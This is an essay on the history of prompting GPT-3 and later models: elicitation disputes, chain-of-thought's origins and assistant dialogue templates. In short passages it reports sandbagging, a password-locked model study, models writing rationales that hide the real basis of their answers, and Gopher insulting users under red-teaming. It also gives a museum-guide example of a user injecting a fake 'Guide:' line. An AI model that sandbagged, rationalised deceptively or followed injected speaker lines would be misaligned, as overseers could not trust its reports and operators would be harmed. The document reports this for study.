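This is much stronger negative evidence than a bad answer to one prompt. The strings were short enough to fit in the context window, the spaces exposed the individual digits, and using log-probabilities removed the effect of random sampling. If GPT-3 had been tracking parity, even with the two labels swapped, the probabilities should have differed consistently between odd and even strings. The only other explanation left for the failure was the wording of the prompt. Branwen also suggested having GPT-3 write out the count step by step. Even if that worked, it would show that GPT-3 could carry out a procedure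 one step at a time, and would not change the finding about immediate answers.

### What the critics could still say

The main complaint in MIT Technology Review is that nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer, and finding one prompt that works does not resolve it. A customer who asks whether a mixture is safe doesn't know the answer, so they can't keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right. For this use, how often GPT-3 is right with the wordings people would naturally choose matters more than the best result anyone can find. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and would be a poor source of medical advice while playing a doctor.

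tra38's *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a collection of notes and prompts, suggested that GPT-3 would be practically useful if it was right at least half the time, because people could rerun the prompt after a wrong answer. That works when they can test the answer, as with a line of code, but not when they have no way to check a fact.

Under Branwen's rule, it is also impossible to prove that GPT-3 can't do a task, because nobody can try every prompt. The number of different prompts that would fill its context window has more than 9,600 digits. tra38 suggested giving up for the time being after several different prompts have failed, since GPT-3 may be able to do the task but finding out could take longer than doing it by hand. This is a sensible rule for spending time, and it also describes a reasonable burden of proof. After enough varied and competent attempts, anyone who still believes GPT-3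 has the ability should produce a prompt that works.

A prompter who knows the answer can also supply part of it without meaning to. The revised grape juice prompt framed the question as one about safety and reduced the possible answers to two, so GPT-3 only had to choose between them. Trying several prompts also makes success more likely, because the prompter stops when the right answer appears. If two prompts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a prompter who is willing to try both is certain to get a "success".

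The same thing happens with small test sets. A model that guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right. Someone who tries 20 prompts, each producing a fresh set of guesses, has a 68% chance of finding at least one that scores eight or better. They may well conclude that the other 19 were badly written.

### How much the wording mattered

Branwen was right that a poor prompt could hide much of what GPT-3 could do. In the GPT-3 paper, the model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Branwen, better prompts raised the score above 70%.

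In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that the format of the prompt, the choice of examples and even their order could move GPT-3's accuracy on a classification task from near chance to near the best published results. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in general. To correct for this, they gave the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and used its answer to adjust its answers to real inputs.

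Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% and "negative" 30% when the input is "N/A", and 60% and 40% when the input is a real review. Dividing each probability for the review by the one for "N/A" gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative". The review made "negative" more likely, although "positive" is still the model's top answer. Zhao and colleagues reported that this correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The correction uses no labelled examples and adds no information about the task, so the information it recovers must already have been in the model's probabilities.

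In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues changed only the order of the examples in a prompt. Four examples can go in 24 orders, and some orders gave excellent results while others did little better than guessing. Larger models had the problem too, and a good order for one model was not reliably good for another. This weakens criticism of a model based on a single prompt, since the order may have been an unlucky one. It also supports the complaint that prompting was unreliable, because nobody could tell by reading a prompt whether its order would work.

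Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, examined how researchers had chosen their prompts. Many had compared candidates on a large set of labelled examples, then reported the best one's score as a few-shot result, as if only the few examples in the prompt had been needed. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only those few examples, the chosen prompts did barely better than randomly picked ones and much worse than prompts chosen with the extra labels. A score obtained with the extra labels can still show what a model is able to do, provided the final test uses new questions, but it overstates what a user with only five examples would get.

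### Telling a missing ability from an unelicited one

Evaluators now use "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do. No single test separates an ability that a model lacks from one that nobody has elicited, but the two possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Test | If the ability is missing | If it is present but unelicited |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts on one set of questions and score them on another | The gains disappear | The gains remain |
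| Compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers | No consistent difference | Right answers gain probability, even when they don't come first |
| Change the format without adding information about the answer | Little or no effect | Sometimes a large effect |
| Use the winning prompt on matched cases with the opposite answer | The same answer to both | The answer changes with the case |
| Fine-tune on a few examples | Slow progress | A rapid jump |

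Parity very clearly fails the second test, and long sums pass the third. The grape juice question needed the fourth test. OpenAI's first outside users could not run the fifth test because the API did not yet support fine-tuning.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover an ability that a model was known to have. They trained models to do a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the ability fully. This makes failure after competent fine-tuning much stronger evidence of a missing ability than failure after prompting. It still isn't proof, because an ability hidden by training might be easier to recover than one that a model has only in a rough form.

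### Elicitation in 2025 and 2026

The dispute of 2020 was partly about two quantities, the best result a model can give and the result a user can count on. Safety evaluators mostly need to know the best result. For example, someone who wants to use a model to build a weapon can try hundreds of prompts, so a test with one ordinary prompt may give false reassurance.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, called for tests that approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model, using the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for developers to reduce the risk of under-elicitation by adapting prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning. It also calls for them to guard against sandbagging, in which a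 model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Few people worried about sandbagging with GPT-3, whose failures had simpler explanations.

These practices follow most of Branwen's argument but add a duty he left out, to search hard before reporting that an ability is absent. How much searching is enough is still a matter of judgement.

Current chat models handle ordinary versions of all the disputed tasks. They normally answer that nobody can "sporgle a morgle", a nonsense phrase Lacker invented, and that grape juice is harmless in cranberry juice. By early 2023 ChatGPT already seemed to answer correctly a set of nonsense questions Hofstadter had published against GPT-3, though it still made things up elsewhere. Current models can also solve the standard letter strings, add long numbers and count the ones in a string, usually by writing out the steps or running a short program. These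 successes are weak evidence about GPT-3, because the newer models have had far more training, much of it aimed at answering questions, and the old test questions have been on the web for six years.

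## Step-by-step reasoning prompts before chain-of-thought had a name

Branwen suggested that GPT-3 write out its count in the parity task because the model can do only a limited number of successive steps per token. It produces each token in one pass through its 96 layers, however hard the problem is. If a problem takes more successive steps than one pass provides, GPT-3 can get the answer in a single token only by luck or from memory. To work the answer out, it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them.

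Writing out intermediate steps helps because a result from the model's top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a token. While the model processes a token, it can use numbers it computed for earlier tokens, but only in higher layers than the ones that produced them. Once it has written "9", the next pass starts with that 9 already worked out. Fifty tokens of working therefore allow a chain of computation up to 4,800 layers long, instead of 96.

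Reynolds and McDonell credited Branwen with the idea that a problem too hard to solve in one pass might be solvable in parts, so his page must have included it by February 2021. They compared GPT-3 to someone taking a test without scratch paper. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, its scores barely beat guessing in some subjects, although its longer writing suggested that it knew a good deal. They suspected that the low scores were partly due to the format, which required the model to give its answer in the first token.

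Later evidence supports this mainly for mathematics. Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found that writing out steps made almost no difference on the same set of questions unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. They tested newer models, but their result suggests that GPT-3's poor scores in other subjects were due more to gaps in its knowledge than to a lack of written steps.

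### What later theory confirmed

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute when it writes different amounts of text before answering:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve |
| In proportion to the length of the input | Also anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise |
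| A polynomial in the length of the input | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row and a long list of swaps, and asks for the final order. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly in one pass for lists of every length. Writing out the steps makes the task easy, because the model can record the order after each swap and only has to do one swap at a time.

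The theorems confirm the general argument of 2020, but they don't explain every failure that people attributed to it, such as transformers' difficulty with parity, which shallow circuits of this kind can compute. *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces that difficulty to training, which is unlikely to find weights that make the output depend on every digit, although such weights exist. The theorems also concern the best possible weights, so they can't show that GPT-3 would write useful steps if asked.

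### Dialogues in AI Dungeon

Players of AI Dungeon were getting GPT-3 to write out steps within weeks of the game adopting it. Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists screenshots from 4chan, an anonymous message board, in which players put problems to fictional characters. These included Holo, a wolf deity from a series of Japanese novels, and Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, who did arithmetic. The directory places the screenshots before two posts by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid on July 17, 2020, but dates them only by year.

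KaryoKleptid also used dialogue in AI Dungeon to lead a character through mathematical problems in steps. One post describes teaching GPT-3 a brute-force "for loop", in which it tries candidate answers one after another and checks each. To solve 3x + 5 = 26 this way, the character would try 5 and get 20, try 6 and get 23, then try 7 and get 26. Each check takes one small multiplication and one addition, and no algebra. Reynolds and McDonell called the results impressive, but noted that a person had guided GPT-3 through the procedure.

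Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) includes enough dialogue to show how much guidance GPT-3 could need. Robertson, again using AI Dungeon, wanted it to add up a list of numbers recursively, by removing the first number, adding it to a running total and repeating with the rest. He asked how to do this and included the hint that the answer had two steps.

GPT-3's first explanation started by taking an item from an empty list. When Robertson asked how that was possible, it answered that it wasn't and that the program would crash, so he asked it to try again. GPT-3 later proposed splitting the list in half, and he objected that he needed only one item at a time. The conversation ended with a workable method, but Robertson had rejected the alternatives.

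Robertson then ran two copies of the game in separate browser tabs. One copy split off the first number, the other kept the total, and he carried the results between them. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct. Twice, when GPT-3 gave no answer, he generated a new reply.

GPT-3 did the small operations, while Robertson chose the procedure, moved the data and decided when to stop. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 could do the parts of the task reliably enough to combine them. It is much weaker evidence that writing out the steps improved GPT-3's arithmetic, because the post doesn't report what happened when he asked directly for the sum of 9, 3, 4 and 5.

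GPT-3 had more trouble with larger numbers. It added 455 and 38 to get 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. Robertson explained the mistake and gave the right answer, 493. GPT-3 then correctly solved two sums that required carrying, but for 115 plus 23, which requires no carrying, it carried a 1 and answered 1241.

One reader pasted Robertson's opening question into the game and got a much less useful reply. Robertson answered that the reader had probably given up too soon and could have corrected GPT-3 as he had. The reader had started with a custom prompt, and AI Dungeon used GPT-2 for the opening passage of such games, so the reply may not have come from GPT-3. Robertson also wrote that finding the right prompts was not trivial and that he had almost quit several times. Another commenter expected that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where the human's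 share of the work was hardest to see.

### Metaprompts

Reynolds and McDonell wanted GPT-3, rather than a person, to write the specific prompt for each problem. They argued that GPT-3 had been trained on many descriptions of how to work through a problem, so a general phrase might be enough to make it write one for the problem at hand. They called such a phrase a metaprompt. The user writes it once and attaches it to any question. The model continues the text with a prompt specific to that question, then uses that prompt to answer.

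Some metaprompts are only a few words long, such as "This problem asks us to". The model has to complete the sentence by restating the problem, and it often goes on to give a procedure for solving it. Others, like the Expert Generator, are templates that alternate fixed text with gaps for the model to fill. The fixed text keeps the model on task, because it is more likely to drift the longer it continues from its own text.

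The best-known metaprompt in "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" is "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The paper tests it on f(f(3)), where f(x) = x*x and the correct answer is 81. GPT-3 correctly replaced the inner call with 3*3, but then multiplied by 3 only once more, instead of multiplying 3*3 by itself, and got 27. Another metaprompt, "To solve this problem," failed in a similar way. GPT-3 correctly wrote f(f(x)) as f(x)*f(x), but reduced this to x*x*x instead of x*x*x*x.

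The mistake is easy to miss. The expanded online version of Reynolds and McDonell's argument at first presented the second of these answers as correct, and nobody pointed out the error for months. A correction followed in November 2021. Plausible steps can make a wrong answer more convincing, so a reader may check it less carefully than a bare "27".

In these failures, GPT-3 needed steps it could carry out correctly, but the metaprompt left the choice of steps to the model. GPT-3 made its error while writing the steps, so the failures don't show that written steps were useless. They also don't show that the problem was too hard for one pass through GPT-3, since 96 layers could easily do two multiplications of small numbers.

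### The SAT analogy

Reynolds and McDonell's other test question came from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The task is to choose which of five pairs has the same relationship as "braggart" and "modesty". A braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience, so the answer is "fledgling" and "experience". The wrong options include "embezzler" and "greed", and "invalid" and "malady", where the person has the trait or condition.

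Given the metaprompt about splitting the problem into steps, GPT-3 writes a sensible plan: identify the relationship in the original pair, do the same for each option, choose the closest, and eliminate options if the answer is unclear. In the expanded online version, it then follows the plan but reaches the wrong answer. It identifies the original pair as opposites, but for each option it mostly notes that both words are nouns and defines them. It narrows the choice to "fledgling" and "experience", the right answer, and "invalid" and "malady". During the elimination, it says that the words in one option after another are not opposites, including "fledgling" and "experience", and chooses "invalid" and "malady".

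The commentary attributes the error to GPT-3's tendency to fall into loops, which outweighed anything it had inferred about the words. A program could avoid this by putting each option in a separate prompt, so that GPT-3 would have no earlier judgements to repeat.

The online version marks each demonstration as right, wrong or impossible to judge. These are the ones with a known answer:

| Metaprompt | f(f(3)) | SAT analogy | Why the sky is blue |
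|---|---|---|---|
| "To solve this problem," | Wrong | Right | Not shown |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Wrong | Wrong | Not shown |
| Analyse each option in turn | Not shown | Wrong | Not shown |
| Expert Generator | Wrong | Not shown | Right |

Two of these demonstrations succeed and five fail. Three more ask how to align artificial general intelligence, a question with no agreed answer. The question about the sky requires recalling a fact and hardly any reasoning, and according to the commentary on the successful analogy, it may have worked only because the right option came first. In the Expert Generator's attempt at f(f(3)), the narrator repeats the question, and each time the simulated expert, John von Neumann, stares at him silently.

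None of the seven examples shows that metaprompts made the original GPT-3 better at reasoning. But seven examples are too few to measure how well a method works, and one failure per prompt is weak evidence. Reynolds and McDonell presented their paper as exploratory and called for tests on a range of tasks and models.

### Answers that come before the reasons

Reynolds and McDonell warned that written steps are useless if they come after the answer. After "The answer is D", the most likely continuation is an argument for D, whether or not D is right, so the steps can only justify a choice already made. GPT-3's answer to f(f(3)) shows the problem. It gave 27 in its first line, correctly worked out in the next that f(3) is 9, and then repeated 27.

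"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" suggested delaying the answer with a phrase such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". This is hard to automate across hundreds of questions because the reasoning can be any length and may never end in a clear answer. A program can force one by stopping the model and adding "Thus, the correct answer is", but it needs a rule for when to do so.

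Their solution used GPT-3's own probabilities. After each generated token, a program calculates how likely the words "Thus, the correct answer is" would be at that point, without adding them. The probability should be low in the middle of an argument and high at its end. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is 0.001% partway through the discussion of the second option, 2% after the discussion of the last option, and 0.1% once the text has moved to a new subject. The program adds the words at the 2% point. It can identify a peak only after the probability has fallen, so it may first have to discard the text generated after the peak.

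This use of the log-probabilities was ingenious but expensive for ordinary customers. With a 500-token prompt and 200 tokens of reasoning, checking after every token would have meant sending about 120,000 tokens, at a cost of around $6 per question on OpenAI's $100 plan. Checking only at the ends of sentences would have been far cheaper.

Putting the reasons first doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on them, either. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions. The reasons they wrote before answering supported that choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. When a prompt without examples hinted that the user favoured a wrong answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

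### From demonstrations to measurements

The first measurements used models other than GPT-3. In March 2021, a month after Reynolds and McDonell's paper, Betz, Richardson and Voigt published *Thinking Aloud*, in which GPT-2 wrote an elaboration of a logic problem before choosing an answer. The elaborations that stayed closest to the problem raised accuracy by up to 24%. GPT-2 seemed to rely on a superficial rule for picking answers, and a good elaboration gave that rule better input, so Betz and colleagues did not conclude that the model was reasoning well.

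In *Show Your Work* (November 2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had models write their calculations in what they called a scratchpad. To evaluate 2x² + 3x + 1 at x = 2, for instance, a model would write the terms 8, 6 and 1 before the total, 15. The researchers tested a Google model with 137 billion parameters, both with solved examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning it on such calculations.

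Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the name "chain of thought" in January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote out the reasoning for each example in an ordinary few-shot prompt, usually with eight examples, so that the model would write its own reasoning for the new question. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school word problems from OpenAI. A small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on problems from the set, according to OpenAI's summary in Branwen's directory.

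In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step" after the question. When the model had finished its reasoning, they added "Therefore, the answer is" and had it complete the sentence. This is close to Reynolds and McDonell's procedure, without the search for the right moment.

| Experiment | Model | Task | Direct answer | With written steps |
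|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues, examples in the prompt | Google, 137 billion weights | Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues, fine-tuned | Google, 137 billion weights | Polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Jason Wei and colleagues | LaMDA, 137 billion weights | GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Jason Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion weights | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
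| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith, simpler word problems | 17.7% | 78.7% |

Kojima and colleagues also compared different phrases on MultiArith. Reynolds and McDonell's sentence about splitting the problem into steps scored 72.2%, which was 6.5 points below the best phrase and more than four times the score for direct answers. So the metaprompt worked well, at least with text-davinci-002, even though it had failed on both of its published problems.

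The original GPT-3 benefited much less than text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" raised the score of its largest version from about 3% to about 20%. This fits the poor results of the 2021 demonstrations. OpenAI had further trained text-davinci-002 on code and on following instructions, and either kind of training could have made its steps more reliable.

Jason Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts clearly improved results only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes did worse than when they answered directly. Models much smaller than this could still learn to use a scratchpad when Nye and colleagues fine-tuned them rather than relying on prompts.

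### Who was first

In April 2026 The Atlantic published Reisner's article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". The gamers do seem to have been among the first to get GPT-3 to reason in writing, but the general idea is older. In 2017, Ling and colleagues trained a neural network to explain algebra problems as it solved them, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. The advance in 2020 was getting something similar from a prompt, without training the model for the task.

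KaryoKleptid and Robertson made that discovery public, with a person supplying much of the procedure. Reynolds and McDonell explained why it should work and proposed a version that needs neither a person nor solved examples, 15 months before Kojima and colleagues did. They therefore have a strong claim to the idea of a general reasoning phrase, but they didn't show that it works, because they reported no accuracy figures and their printed examples mostly failed. Betz and colleagues made the earliest measurements described here, on GPT-2, and Jason Wei and colleagues showed that the gains could be large on standard tests and depended on the model.

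Readers of the 2020 dialogues could not tell how much of the success was due to the method and how much to the player's persistence. Once the method had a name and a benchmark, anyone with access to a large model could repeat the 2022 experiments and measure the results.

### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Current reasoning models don't need a phrase to make them write steps, because developers train them to do it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described one way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with reasoning followed by an answer, and a program checks only the answers. Training then makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely, in proportion to

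advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Nobody has to write or judge the steps. This training raised a base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

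Such models have since gone far beyond school problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. But the warning about rationalisation still applies. The essay also describes a 2025 paper that found that 30% to 60% of reasoning steps in open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions.

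Most models still depend on writing out their reasoning for long problems. Branwen's directory summarises a 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues, which estimated that frontier models without written reasoning succeed half the time on problems about three minutes long. Models may not always be limited to a fixed number of steps per token. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a term that usually means running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. A model built that way could do more of its work without writing it in a form people can read.

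## Dialogue prompts and the first AI assistant characters

KaryoKleptid and Robertson talked to GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, which kept their conversations going. Outside the game, anyone who wanted to talk to a base model had to set up the conversation in the prompt, usually as a transcript that ended where the other speaker would reply.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) includes an example of how a base model continues a question given without a dialogue transcript. The paper describes Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The researchers gave Gopher only the words "What am I thinking?" and sampled three completions. All three could follow the question on a blog, but none is a reply to it. One was a note by someone awake in bed at 12:37 on a Friday night. In another, someone planned which films to see now that the Golden Globes were over. The third was a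 list of further questions, including "Where am I headed?"

### The parts of a dialogue template

Suppose a museum wants visitors to be able to question a guide. Its template opens with a sentence introducing a conversation between a visitor and a patient guide who admits when she doesn't know something. A short sample exchange about the opening hours follows. Then come the label "Visitor:", a gap for the real visitor's question, and the label "Guide:" on a new line with nothing after it. A program runs the conversation:

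1. It puts the visitor's question in the gap and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model continues from "Guide:", where an answer in the guide's voice is the likeliest text.
3. The program watches for the stop sequence "Visitor:". When the model generates it, the program ends the completion and shows the visitor everything before that label.
4. The program adds the visitor's next message to the transcript, puts another "Guide:" after it and sends everything again.

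Each part rules out some other continuation:

| Part left out | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Description of the speakers | The model has to infer the guide's character from the question, so a silly question may get a silly guide |
| Sample exchange | Replies vary in length and style, and may include stage directions |
| "Visitor:" before the question | The question may look like the heading of an article |
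| "Guide:" at the end | The model may add to the visitor's question before answering it |
| Stop sequence | The model writes the visitor's next question, answers it and carries on |
| Earlier turns | The guide can't know what "it" means in "How old is it?" |

The model writes the visitor's lines as well as the guide's because both belong to the transcript, where an answer is usually followed by another question. Only the program treats one speaker as a real person. Newer models still show traces of this behavior. *What Claude Saw Below* describes output from a later model that included an invented dialogue with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, although this is a single anecdote.

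A visitor can also write the guide's lines by typing "Guide:" and a promise of free entry. The model then continues a transcript in which the guide has already made the promise. The museum's program can delete labels from what visitors type, but it can't remove every phrase that might have a similar effect. Chat services later officially adopted such labels. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document about how the company's models should behave, lists five roles, including developer, user and assistant, which determine whose instructions take priority in a conflict.

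The transcript is also the guide's only memory. If the opening takes 150 tokens and each exchange takes 80, GPT-3's context window has room for 23 exchanges. After that, the program has to cut something. Cutting from the top removes the description first, and the guide may lose its character, so a careful programmer keeps the description and drops the oldest exchanges. Long conversations were also expensive, because OpenAI charged for the whole transcript at every turn. The opening and twenty exchanges come to 1,750 tokens of text, but the museum would have paid for 19,800, or about $1 on the $100 plan.

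### OpenAI's presets and conversations with the dead

OpenAI's API came with presets, ready-made prompts that users could load and edit. The 2020 chat preset introduced a conversation with a helpful, friendly AI assistant and labelled the speakers "Human" and "AI". Lacker had used the question-answering preset for his test. A later version of that preset added a description of a highly intelligent question-answering bot that replied "Unknown" to nonsense.

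Changing the description in the same template could produce a different speaker. Branwen's *GPT-3* page mentions that Andrew Mayne used the model for conversations with historical figures such as Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. Lovelace's name is a specification by proxy, standing in for a longer description, because a model trained on the web has probably been trained on biographies of her and some of her own writing. The name "AI assistant" gave GPT-3 much less to draw on. Its training text would have included robots from fiction, jokes about phone assistants and predictions about future machines, but hardly any records of an AI that could discuss any topic a person raised.

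### Anthropic's 14 conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested how far a prompt alone could make a base model helpful, honest and harmless. Their models had 13 million to 52 billion weights. Two of the researchers wrote the 4,600-word prompt, which consists of 14 invented conversations. At a typical four tokens for every three words, that is about 6,000 tokens, three times GPT-3's context window. The prompt filled most of the 8,192-token context window of Anthropic's models before the user typed anything.

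jareddk published the full text in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The prompt opens by introducing dialogues between various people and an AI assistant with traits including being polite, emotionally aware, "humble-but-knowledgeable" and practical, without letting caution get too much in the way of being useful. When someone asks whether pasta water needs salt, the assistant eventually suggests cooking two pots and tasting both. When asked about the 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy". The user has no internet access, so it gives its best recollection and asks them to check it. In the longest conversations, it helps someone think about a friend's parenting and questions another person about a tingling hand before suggesting urgent care.

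Askell and colleagues describe this assistant as always polite, helpful and accurate, but it makes some mistakes. It says the name Python is probably arbitrary, but the language is named after Monty Python. It also doesn't object when a user claims that Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the Constitution. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples, so small errors in the assistant prompt could also make a model's answers worse, although nobody seems to have tested a corrected prompt.

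### What the prompt changed

Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 pairs of responses, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and 50 for other behaviour, and checked whether the models favoured the better response in each pair. They scored a response *a* to a query *q* by

I(a, q) = log[P(a | q) / P(a)]

This measures how much the query raises the response's probability, so a long response isn't penalised just for its length. The prompt improved the scores, and the improvement grew with model size. It also raised the harmlessness scores, even though, according to Askell and colleagues, none of its conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. They took this as a form of generalisation, which it probably is, but the prompt gives more help than their account suggests. In one conversation, a user demands the "right answer" on whether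 women should be housewives, and the assistant twice declines to give a personal verdict before explaining the United Nations' position on women's rights.

The models scored highest on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic because they had seen the same models make things up in conversation. The honesty questions partly measured knowledge, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that an honest answer depends on what the particular model knows.

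To measure toxicity, the researchers sampled continuations of 1,000 sentences from a standard test set, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Toxicity increased with model size without the prompt, but tended to decrease with size when the prompt was used. On programming tests, the prompt worsened the performance of small models and improved that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. It slightly lowered LAMBADA scores at every size, but differences in format affected those scores far more.

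Paid workers also chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest response, about 6,000 times. They somewhat preferred models prompted with all 14 conversations to models prompted with only one. Askell and colleagues list among their findings that people significantly preferred prompted models, but they left unprompted models out of this test because such models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or generate the stop sequence, "Human:". The test therefore compared only long prompts with short ones, and the evidence for using a prompt at all is that the models failed to hold a conversation without one.

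### Context distillation

A 6,000-token prompt takes up space and costs computing time at every turn. Askell and colleagues dealt with this by training the prompt's effect into the weights, which they called context distillation. The original model reads ordinary text with the prompt *C* in front of it. A copy reads the same text without the prompt, and training adjusts the copy's weights θ to reduce

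L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here p₀ gives the original model's probabilities and p_θ the copy's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ and is zero when they agree. In an invented example, the prompted original follows a question with a 90% probability of an answer and 10% of a further question, while the copy starts at 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. When the copy reaches 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12.

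Fine-tuning a model on a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. If a model's context holds the numbers from 1 to 63, it predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list has learned that such lists are common, but it has no reason to start a new document with 64. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the effect of having the prompt in context. The distilled models behaved much as they did with the prompt, and distillation produced the gains on TruthfulQA that Lin and colleagues later cited. They did slightly worse in conversation, where workers preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Another drawback, which no test measured, is that people can't read a character from the weights the way they can read and edit a prompt.

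### Dialogue-Prompted Gopher

DeepMind tried the same approach in the same month. Its prompt described Gopher's role, with an instruction to be respectful, polite and inclusive, and included the start of a conversation with a fictional user. In that conversation, Gopher avoided offensive language and declined some kinds of question. In a later discussion of cell biology, Gopher stayed on topic and gave a correct link to a source, but wrongly implied that all single-celled organisms are prokaryotes. In another transcript, it claimed to have searched for information, which it could not do.

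DeepMind then compared the prompt with fine-tuning, the usual way of building a chatbot. It fine-tuned a copy of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and asked people which version's responses they preferred. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned copy 50% of the time, which surprised the researchers. *Scaling Language Models* gives the margin of error as 0.04%, probably a slip for 0.04, or four percentage points, because chance alone would move such a result by two or three points. The fine-tuned copy was also given the dialogue prompt during the test, so the result shows that fine-tuning added nothing noticeable to the prompt, but not how the copy would have done without it.

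As at Anthropic, the prompt changed the effect of model size on toxicity. Without it, larger models responded to toxic text more toxically than smaller ones did. With it, toxicity fell slightly as models grew, except after the most toxic inputs. The comparison isn't exact because one condition used sentences as inputs and the other used questions. In a parallel study, Perez and colleagues had Gopher generate hostile questions for the prompted version, which told discriminatory jokes and insulted the user despite being prompted to be polite. It sometimes mentioned that its instructions forbade something and then did it anyway.

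### The argument of "the void"

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, an essay of about 17,000 words, argues that today's assistants descend from a fictional character whose creators left most of it blank. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. A base model predicts text by inferring what kind of writer produced it.
2. The first assistant prompts asked base models to predict an AI that did not yet exist, so their training text contained no real examples of it.
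3. The prompts and early training specified a manner, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, but hardly anything about who or what was speaking.
4. Models therefore had to fill in the rest from whatever else they had learned.
5. People wrote about the resulting assistants, their text entered later training data, and newer models learned from it what an AI assistant is like.

In the comments under *the void*, nostalgebraist summarized its main claim, saying that most, and perhaps all, of an assistant's noticeable qualities were either chosen by people early on, possibly without much thought, or filled in by the models.

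Anthropic's prompt supports the third step quite well. The prompt is long, but nobody in its 14 conversations asks the assistant what it is, whether it will remember the user or what it wants. Askell and colleagues gave the assistant a considerate manner and human expressions, such as describing its memory as hazy. They also wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities. A related worry was that a prompt might produce only an imitation of honesty, for instance an assistant that implies it can book a flight.

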